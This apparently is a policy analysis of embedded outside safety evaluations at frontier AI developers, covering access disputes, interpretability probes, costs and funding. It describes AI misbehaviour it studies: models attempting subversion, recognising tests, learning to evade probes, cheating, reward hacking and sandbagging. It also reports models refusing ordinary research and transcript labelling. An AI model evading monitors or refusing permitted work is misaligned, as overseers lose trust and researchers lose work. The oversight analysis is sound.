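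| Apollo at OpenAI | 4 months | Selected released and unreleased models; training checkpoints | Not on the list of promised access | Four claims close to Apollo's own proposal | OpenAI may ask to remove confidential evidence; Apollo may explain the effect |
| METR at OpenAI | Two assessments planned | Samples from checkpoints of one large run | Not on the list of promised access | METR, within the agreed run and access | OpenAI's general rules |
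| Transluce at OpenAI | 6 weeks | A handful of models, at least one internal | Raw chain of thought; no mention of activations | Transluce, within a review of OpenAI's own tests | OpenAI may ask to remove non-public information; no results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Findings to appear as the work proceeds | Models during training | Yes | Work centres on training runs, mainly for OpenAI's researchers | OpenAI's general rules |

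### What Goodfire will do with the internals

Goodfire will send interpretability researchers to OpenAI, where they will use the company's own platform to analyse model internals. They mainly aim to monitor training runs, find out what goes wrong in them and improve alignment. This goes further than any outside evaluation that Charnock and colleagues knew of in January.

Goodfire's work with Ai2's open data showed what it can do with access to both a model's internals and its training data. OpenAI's models are far more capable than the ones Goodfire studied, and outsiders have never been able to examine their training this way. How much of that work Goodfire can repeat with OpenAI's models will depend on details that the phrase "analyze model internals" doesn't specify, such as whether its researchers may change activations and influence training.

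The difficulty for everyone else is that the results are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, according to the company's announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes. They will use the findings to make their models safer, and Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. That is a looser commitment than Apollo's two reports, each of which is supposed to give methods, conclusions and limitations. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work, though he welcomes the extra help with interpretability.

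Contract work can still make models safer. OpenAI's staff may fix a fault within days if a researcher tells them about it during training, whereas a public report might appear months after the model's release. But a private conversation between OpenAI and Goodfire does little to help outsiders judge whether to trust OpenAI's claims.

There is also a technical reason to keep the two jobs apart. If OpenAI changes its training whenever a Goodfire probe detects bad behaviour, the model may learn to evade the probe without behaving better. For much the same reason, METR praised OpenAI for not training against the chain of thought. A probe used to correct training is therefore weaker evidence in an audit, and an independent assessor would want to test the finished model with probes that the developer did not use in training.

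Goodfire has some independence from its host. According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned OpenAI down. But OpenAI is an obvious customer for Goodfire's tools.

Under the announced terms, OpenAI has not promised activation access to the assessors with the clearest duty to inform the public, and the group that will study activations works mainly for OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI could change this without letting any data leave its premises by allowing Apollo's team to run probes on the checkpoints it has already promised them, perhaps with Goodfire's tools.

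### The dispute over Apollo's scope

Critics objected to the pilots as soon as OpenAI announced them. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the assessors' access was very narrow. Only two of the four groups seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, replied that the company was sharing some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI also said no standards for embedded assessments existed yet and it expected to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

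In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, also complained, writing that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, said this mischaracterized the initial access the company had intended to give. He said he was disappointed that Apollo had tried to influence the decision in public while the two sides were still talking.

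Chen's answer may be consistent with the announcement, which divided Apollo's work into two stages and promised only "selected" models and checkpoints. OpenAI may intend to widen access later. But the promise for the first stage already covered more than one model, as well as test results and behaviour flagged by OpenAI's monitors. If Meinke's description is right, OpenAI is offering less than that. Nightingale reached the same conclusion in a memo and judged the access insufficient for the claims Apollo is supposed to assess. Its researchers said the limits could prevent a definitive finding, as EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports.

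The scope matters so much because most of Apollo's claims say that something did not happen. A single example can disprove such a claim, but supporting it requires broad coverage. Suppose a model attempted subversion k times, and Apollo sees a random fraction f of the records. Even if Apollo recognises every attempt it sees, the chance that it sees none is roughly:

chance of missing every attempt = (1 − f)^k

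If there were five attempts, the chance of missing all of them is 59% with a tenth of the records and about 3% with half. The formula also assumes that the records are selected at random. If OpenAI chooses which part of training to show, the attempts could be concentrated in the part it doesn't show, and finding none would be weak evidence about the rest.

Examining one part of one model's training could still help Apollo assess the claim about training incentives, for example by showing that a particular set of tasks rewarded subversion. But Apollo could not use it to establish that models had behaved well when used inside the company.

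The disagreement also affects the debate over regulation. According to Faisal, OpenAI has argued that the US government lacks the expertise to evaluate frontier models and that the industry can keep itself safe by hosting outside assessors. That argument is weaker if the assessors say they can't see enough to evaluate the models. But Apollo was able to complain publicly within three weeks of the announcement, and an evaluator under an ordinary confidentiality agreement might not have dared to.

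### The case for working inside

GovAI, a research institute that studies AI governance, published the most detailed general argument in September, in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. Its first author, Charnock, also led the proposal for three access levels. The paper starts from the fact that a model's risks depend partly on how its developer uses and governs it internally. An evaluator with only an interface to the model can't see which permissions the company gives its agents or what happens when staff notice a problem.

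Evaluators inside the company can also change direction as they learn more. In the Hugging Face investigation, the researchers asked for better data after each of their first two reports and got it. METR's summary of Sol, by contrast, had to rely on a questionnaire for information about the company's practices.

GovAI adds that a developer can protect its secrets better when evaluators work on the developer's systems. Recent attacks on METR support this. Attackers stole one of its API keys for public models earlier in 2026 and later probed its public infrastructure, although METR believes they reached no sensitive information. A company that sent unreleased checkpoints to several small non-profits would have to trust the security of each. OpenAI instead provides Transluce with devices and a workspace.

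Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident because its causes arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model could also do damage inside a company long before release, for example by corrupting the training of its successor. Apollo also cites evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested.

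There is good evidence that outside evaluators' existing access was too limited to catch the attack. One of the models involved was internal, so no evaluation tied to a public release would have covered it in time. METR had tested Sol only weeks earlier and had seen it cheat, but it had no way to observe what large groups of agents would do together on OpenAI's systems. It is much less certain that embedded evaluators would have prevented the attack, because they would have needed to be looking at the right experiment among many during a few days in July.

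Embedding evaluators in a company helps less with evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, unless they can also see the model's activations. A team that reads transcripts of real internal use partly avoids this problem, because real use gives the model fewer signs that it is being tested. But if the team has to run new tests, the model may recognise them just as easily on OpenAI's premises as through an API.

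Apollo Research also describes a way to check developers' claims without exposing trade secrets. An outsider could examine sensitive details of training and publish only the conclusion, which would make the developer's claim more credible. Evaluators who worked with several developers could also develop expertise in finding subversion that no single company has much commercial reason to develop. Apollo acknowledges that this depends on such reviews becoming normal practice, rather than a special arrangement with one cooperative company.

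METR's work at Anthropic is close to this arrangement and shows its drawback. Publishing only conclusions works well for a question with a clear answer, such as whether a developer trained on a certain kind of data. It works less well when experts have to weigh ambiguous evidence, because readers then have to trust the evaluator's judgement as well as its honesty.

### Dependence and secrecy

An evaluator who needs a company's permission to work there has a reason not to upset it. METR is unusually open about this in its Hugging Face report. It says it knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, although it stands by its conclusions.

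Refusing payment doesn't remove this pressure. METR took no fee from either company, and Transluce is taking none from OpenAI, but both still rely on the companies for access to models, computing and data. OpenAI must also approve each Transluce employee who joins the pilot, and may screen them for problems with security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. These grounds are reasonable, but the company being assessed is the one applying them.

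Evaluators have tried to protect themselves by negotiating the right to describe the limits on their work, which Apollo calls "meta-transparency". This is a useful safeguard against quiet interference, since a developer that blocks an important request can expect the evaluator to report it. But a reader who learns that OpenAI withheld some data still doesn't know what the data would have shown.

Rules about talking to staff may harm an investigation more than redactions do. Employees often know about problems that nobody wrote down, and Von Arx points out that they can tell an assessor what it has overlooked. At OpenAI, Apollo can talk freely about substantive matters only with employees the company has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI first. Apollo can ask OpenAI to approve more people.

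Apollo also can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. The rule prevents an assessor from publishing gossip as fact, but it also means an employee who wants to report a problem to Apollo may first have to tell the company about the conversation.

Whoever is right, a recent dispute at OpenAI might make employees hesitate to tell an embedded assessor anything the company has not cleared. On 1 October, CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* reported that three safety researchers had left after OpenAI accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. In an open letter, they denied wrongdoing and said the company's statements had made former colleagues "afraid to speak", according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers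 Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). OpenAI said it had dismissed them for a significant breach of trust and not for raising safety concerns.

### A handful of people

METR's work at Anthropic comes to about 28 person-weeks. Apollo's six people will spend about 100 person-weeks at OpenAI if they work full-time for four months. These are large investigations for outside evaluators, but the companies they examine train several models at a time and run tens of thousands of agents.

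The work also falls to very few organisations. One of them, METR, has tested new models for both OpenAI and Anthropic, reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, tested both companies' monitoring systems and investigated the Hugging Face attack. Its staff can compare the companies' practices, which is valuable. But a systematic mistake by METR could affect much of what the public knows about both companies, and few other groups have had the access to notice it.

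Apollo has a long relationship with OpenAI too. The two have worked together on training methods meant to prevent scheming and on models' awareness of being tested. Apollo's staff therefore know the company's methods well and will need less time to get started. They may also be judging techniques they helped to test.

GovAI recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every three months. It wants them to start with alignment, the monitoring of internal agents, and those agents' permissions and security controls. Current pilots are much shorter and more limited. A continuous programme would require evaluators to keep a permanent team at each developer, including interpretability researchers if the assessments are to cover anything that doesn't appear in the models' written output.

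## Who pays, and which groups can afford which kind of study?

A permanent team of ten assessors at one developer would cost about $2 million a year at $100 an hour each, not including computing, and few outside groups could pay that.

### What each group can spend

Doctoral students mostly use whatever GPUs their department owns. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal et al., 2024) surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions and found that a typical respondent could use between one and eight GPUs at a time. One is enough for Llama 3.1 8B, which takes up 16 gigabytes. A student with $1,000 could also rent an H100 for 365 hours, but Kimi K3 needs eight B300s, which the same money would rent for less than 12 hours.

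Public programmes help pay for research on the larger open models. The US National Science Foundation awarded NDIF $9 million in 2024, which is why a student can patch Llama 3.1 405B for free. The foundation also leads a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which since January 2024 has given US researchers and educators free use of computers owned by government centres and technology companies.

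University laboratories vary too much for one budget to represent them all, but one with $100,000 for computing could keep Kimi K3 running for 48 days. It could instead train and label a million-feature dictionary for one layer of Llama 3.1 405B for about $7,000, of which $5,000 is for labelling, and still afford a dozen failed attempts. Training unlabelled transcoders for all 126 layers would cost only about $50,000 because the layers share one run of the model, but labelling every feature would add about $630,000. Many laboratories will probably run short of people before GPUs, because an engineer who can modify SGLang would cost about $200,000 a year at $100 an hour.

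The largest nonprofit evaluators have far more. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) reports that donors gave about $38 million to a joint project with the research organisation RAND, including roughly $17 million for METR. In August 2026, METR's *Updates* announced commitments of around $71 million in six months, some of which presumably covers several years. At $316,000 each, $71 million would pay for more than 200 dictionaries of the largest size priced earlier.

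Epoch AI's *Funders* lists two grants from Coefficient Giving: $600,000 for computing in July 2026, enough to rent 25 H100s for a year, and $22.7 million for general support in October.

AISI is the best-funded government institute that has published interpretability work. The British government started the body that became AISI with £100 million in 2023. AISI can afford to retrain open models, as it did for the sandbagging game, and it gives money to METR.

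Frontier developers spend far more. The FRONTIER Act would cover only companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. Their interpretability teams may still have to compete for GPUs that the companies could use for training or rent to customers.

Goodfire pays for its research with investors' money and sales. It raised $50 million in April 2025 and another $150 million in February 2026, at a valuation of $1.25 billion. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke with Goodfire several times during the summer, while OpenAI's staff tried to work out how its AI had caused security breaches. The price OpenAI considered, more than $5 billion, was about seventy times METR's new commitments. A purchase would have given OpenAI, whose own models need outside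 study, control of one of the few outside groups able to study a trillion-parameter model.

### Which studies each group can do

The table combines these budgets with the methods' costs and the access developers have granted so far. Here, a "small model" has up to about ten billion parameters.

| Group | Small open model | Open model with a trillion parameters or more | Closed frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
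| Doctoral student | Probes, patching, small dictionaries, tracing with published transcoders | Short sessions of probing or patching; money rules out large dictionaries | Prompts and replies; permission rules out the rest |
| University laboratory | Nearly every method | Probes, patching, a dictionary for one layer; money and a lack of engineers rule out fully labelled transcoders for every layer | Prompts and replies; permission rules out the rest |
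| Nonprofit evaluator | Every method | Most methods, if it can hire the engineers; money limits the largest transcoders | Raw chains of thought and checkpoints under some agreements; permission usually rules out probes and patching |
| Government institute | Every method | Most methods, with the same limits | Often only prompts and replies; permission rules out the rest, though the European Commission can request more by law |
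| Frontier developer | Every method | Every method | Every method on its own models; permission rules out rivals' models |

METR's new commitments are 71,000 times the student's $1,000, but neither could run a three-dollar probe on Claude or GPT without the developer's consent.

That could change for a few groups. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Dario Amodei had proposed access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams. If METR's access includes Anthropic's tools for reading activations, METR could try a probe on a closed model for very little money.

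### What one investigation cost

An outside study can be expensive even without activations. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that the three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack used roughly $400,000 in API credits, mostly because they needed AI agents to read the evidence. At $100 an hour, their 18 person-days at OpenAI would cost about $14,400, so the credits cost nearly thirty times as much as the researchers' time, not counting work they did elsewhere. The same $400,000 would pay to run Kimi K3 on rented GPUs for more than six months.

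Speed mattered too, and the team repeatedly asked OpenAI to raise its limit, which went from 40 million tokens per minute to 180 million and then 400 million. Many of the 1,300 transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If they averaged two million, reading them all once would take 65 minutes at the first limit and 6.5 minutes at the last. On a two-day visit, the higher limit lets a team check many more questions against the full evidence.

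METR took no payment from OpenAI for this work. But METR says AI companies give it "significant free tokens" for evaluations, research and engineering, so OpenAI may have covered most or all of the $400,000.

Credits from the developer under investigation also encourage researchers to use that developer's models. The researchers read transcripts with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, and found that it often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. They acknowledged that their method would not be reliable if the reviewing agents were deceptive. An investigator could repeat part of the analysis with an open-weight model running on the developer's premises, which would keep the transcripts confidential. One Kimi K3 server would add about $87 an hour to the cost.

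Hall and Thompson tested AI reviewers on transcripts that people had labelled. At a threshold that flagged 5% of harmless transcripts, the strongest reviewers caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. Most of the sandbagging came from models that researchers had told to sabotage their tasks, so real cases might look different.

Even a low rate of false alarms creates a lot of work for people:

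false alarms = false-alarm rate × number of harmless transcripts

Suppose 1% of 100,000 transcripts contain sandbagging. The reviewer would catch about 800 of the 1,000 real cases and wrongly flag 4,950 other transcripts. If a person spent ten minutes checking each flagged transcript, the work would take about 960 hours and cost $96,000. Hall and Thompson conclude that AI reviewers are useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is, but that the models they tested are unsuitable when an auditor has to catch almost every case.

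Finding people to do the checking may be harder than paying them. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert to match every role on the development team. By that standard, an audit team without an interpretability researcher couldn't properly check a developer's probes, even with full access to the model. Smaller questions need fewer people. METR and Redwood each sent one employee to test OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents, and the two employees found several new weaknesses in three weeks.

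### When the developer pays

Evaluators can earn the most by selling their services to developers, but an evaluator that wants another contract has a reason to please the client. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes the largest arrangement so far. Accenture, a consulting company, will test models and their safeguards and assess the models' alignment, with its AI business Faculty leading the work. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, an average of at least $200 million a year, in building capacity for this kind of evaluation. In the announcement, neither company commits to spending all of that on assessing Anthropic.

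Accenture also has a large business interest in Claude. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture, a consulting practice built around Claude, and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A damaging report on Claude's safety could therefore hurt Accenture's own sales.

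Anthropic acknowledges the problem and says funding should eventually come from a shared or government fund, but it will pay Accenture directly because neither exists yet. Its October update added that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, but the part of it that sells Claude depends on Anthropic. The FRONTIER Act's ban on financial interests between auditor and developer would also call this relationship into question, and regulators might well reject the arrangement.

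Anthropic's share test, as worded, covers evaluators that own part of a developer. But Anthropic owns part of Goodfire, which now works inside OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. A sound rule would also cover developers that own part of an evaluator, and would require evaluators to disclose any stake a client's competitors hold in them. OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessments include conflict disclosures and cool-off periods.

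Some developers supply computing instead of a fee. Transluce takes no payment for its pilot, but OpenAI covers the computing. OpenAI also promised Apollo the tools and computing for independent tests, according to terms that Mowshowitz quotes. This arrangement removes the evaluator's profit motive and avoids handing confidential models to an outside cloud company. But the developer still decides how large the experiments can be, and an evaluator that needs more computing has to explain why, which may reveal what it has found. They could prevent this by agreeing at the start on a fixed quota, plus a reserve that the evaluator can use without explanation.

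No funding model protects evaluators from becoming too friendly with the people they assess. Chiodo describes auditors who get a badge and a desk, enjoy Friday drinks with the staff, and then find it hard to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, a professor emerita of law at Newcastle University, says embedding is likely to cause "cultural capture". But Chiodo also stresses that auditors need to talk to staff, so keeping them apart isn't a good answer. An evaluator could rotate its people between companies and have colleagues who never worked on site review the conclusions.

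### Donations

METR refuses money from AI companies and can't accept donations made by, or at the direction of, frontier AI companies' employees. An earlier METR post, *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, said the organisation was then open to donations from such employees as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and supplied less than half its funding. The post also said that several companies provided free model access for research even when METR wasn't evaluating a particular model.

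Under the stricter rule, METR can criticise a developer without losing its income. It may still lose access or free tokens, and losing the tokens matters more now that one investigation can use $400,000 worth. METR could set aside part of its $71 million to buy tokens at the public price, but this would not help with models that developers don't sell.

Relying on donors also creates pressure. Many donors give because they believe advanced AI is dangerous, so an evaluator may worry that a reassuring result would make its work seem less urgent. Depending on one donor makes this worse. METR reduces the risk by drawing on many foundations, individuals and pooled funds, and by publishing its conflict-of-interest policy. Donations are also a poor basis for permanent supervision, because a foundation can change its priorities while developers keep training new models.

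### Governments and levies

Public money can support work that neither customers nor donors want to pay for, including NDIF's shared servers. METR also earns a small part of its income by giving the European AI Office technical help on assessing loss of control. But governments buy AI systems and want their own countries' companies to succeed, so a state evaluator may face pressure to be lenient. A change of government can end a programme before researchers have finished using it. Multi-year budgets and a legal right to publish would offer some protection.

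A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* contrasts OpenAI's restrictive terms with those of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes. The reader proposes that Congress make AI companies submit to investigation when an incident is severe enough. A publicly funded investigator with that power would not need an invitation or free tokens from the company.

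Under a levy, developers would have to pay into a fund that they don't control, and the fund would choose the evaluators. The share each developer pays could depend on its revenue:

developer's share = total budget × developer's revenue ÷ revenue of all covered developers

The United States already uses a similar levy in finance. Listed companies pay fees to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit them. The companies still choose and pay their auditors, so an AI levy that also paid the evaluators would go further.

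The cost would be small for the developers. Brundage and colleagues estimate that their third assurance level, which includes white-box access, costs several million dollars a year. A company that barely meets the FRONTIER Act's spending threshold spends an average of $333 million a year, so a $5 million audit would add 1.5% to its spending. For the very large developers, which spend at least ten times as much, it would add 0.15% or less.

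A levy would break the direct link between an evaluator's findings and its income, but the fund would still depend on the industry's money. Developers could lobby for a lower rate or for sympathetic members on the fund's board. Congress could reduce this risk by fixing the rate in law, limiting how many board members come from the industry, and requiring the fund to publish its reasons for choosing each evaluator. Developers could start a voluntary pool sooner, which would fit Anthropic's preference for shared funding, but any company that disliked a report could stop contributing.

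### The model access gap

*Model access for third-parties*, an essay from mid-2026, argues that lack of access to the best AI models may soon limit outsiders more than lack of money or staff. Developers' employees can use a new model for research months before anyone else. As models do more of the work, outsiders with older ones will fall behind however many people they hire. The essay suggests that giving outsiders the same models as insiders might help more than increasing outside organisations' staff tenfold.

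Let uplift be the number of times faster that AI makes research, T the present date, and δ the delay before outsiders get the same model. The advantage of insiders is then:

access gap = uplift(T) / uplift(T − δ)

If uplift grows at a constant exponential rate, a three-month delay always gives insiders the same advantage. The essay's forecast is that growth will accelerate, so the same delay would give insiders a larger and larger advantage. Its figures, based on the AI Futures forecasting model, imply that a three-month delay would make insiders 1.4 times as fast as outsiders in June 2028, about 9 times in February 2029, and 20 times in May 2029.

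These figures are for software research and depend on a forecast of extremely rapid progress. According to the essay, they probably overstate the gap for outsiders, whose work often benefits less from AI. They are a reason to take delays seriously, but they are weak evidence for any particular ratio.

The essay lists five causes of the gap, starting with the ones its author expects to be worst. Developers may never release their best models, or may release them late. Safeguards may block legitimate research, prices and rate limits may restrict use, and outsiders may be unable to fine-tune a model for their own work. In the discussion below the essay, its author gave perhaps a 10% chance that the Mythos generation would be the last one widely available. Anthropic and OpenAI have released newer models since then, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra.

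Safeguards seem to be a bigger problem than the essay said. Several researchers disagreed with its claim that safeguards were not yet restricting safety researchers much. One reported that cybersecurity safeguards had seriously hindered work on controlling AI systems, and another that Fable often refused ordinary research on strategy. Fable 5 and Opus 5 also refused when Hall and Thompson asked them to label transcripts of misbehaviour, though the team suspected that a different prompt would have worked.

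The essay is optimistic that philanthropists could spend billions of dollars on AI labour for outsiders if developers charged no markup. It suggests that donors protect themselves against rising prices by investing in computing and related assets. These investments could help pay for research, but they would also make the evaluators' donors richer when the AI industry does well, which is the kind of financial tie that METR's funding rules are meant to avoid.

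Outsiders may also find it hard to measure the gap. Evaluators with special access may not want to disclose that access, since attackers might try to steal their keys and other groups might pester the developer for the same terms. Some people in the discussion accepted this, while others argued that safety groups should be free to complain about missing access. METR usually describes its access when it publishes an evaluation.

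Interpretability researchers need access to study models as well as to use them as research assistants. A university group could have the newest model write all its code and still be unable to record that model's activations. One reply to the essay makes this distinction and argues that access for studying models is about as important as access for using them. It calls for interfaces that let outsiders fine-tune models, examine their internals and write the opening words of the models' responses.

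The same reply gives a reason to expect such interfaces to become cheaper. As models grow more capable, developers will want to rely less on trusting every employee, so they will need internal tools that stay safe even if an attacker gets an employee's access. They could offer the same tools to outsiders at little extra cost. According to the reply, it would be feasible to let in about one outsider for every five employees with access without increasing the risk much.
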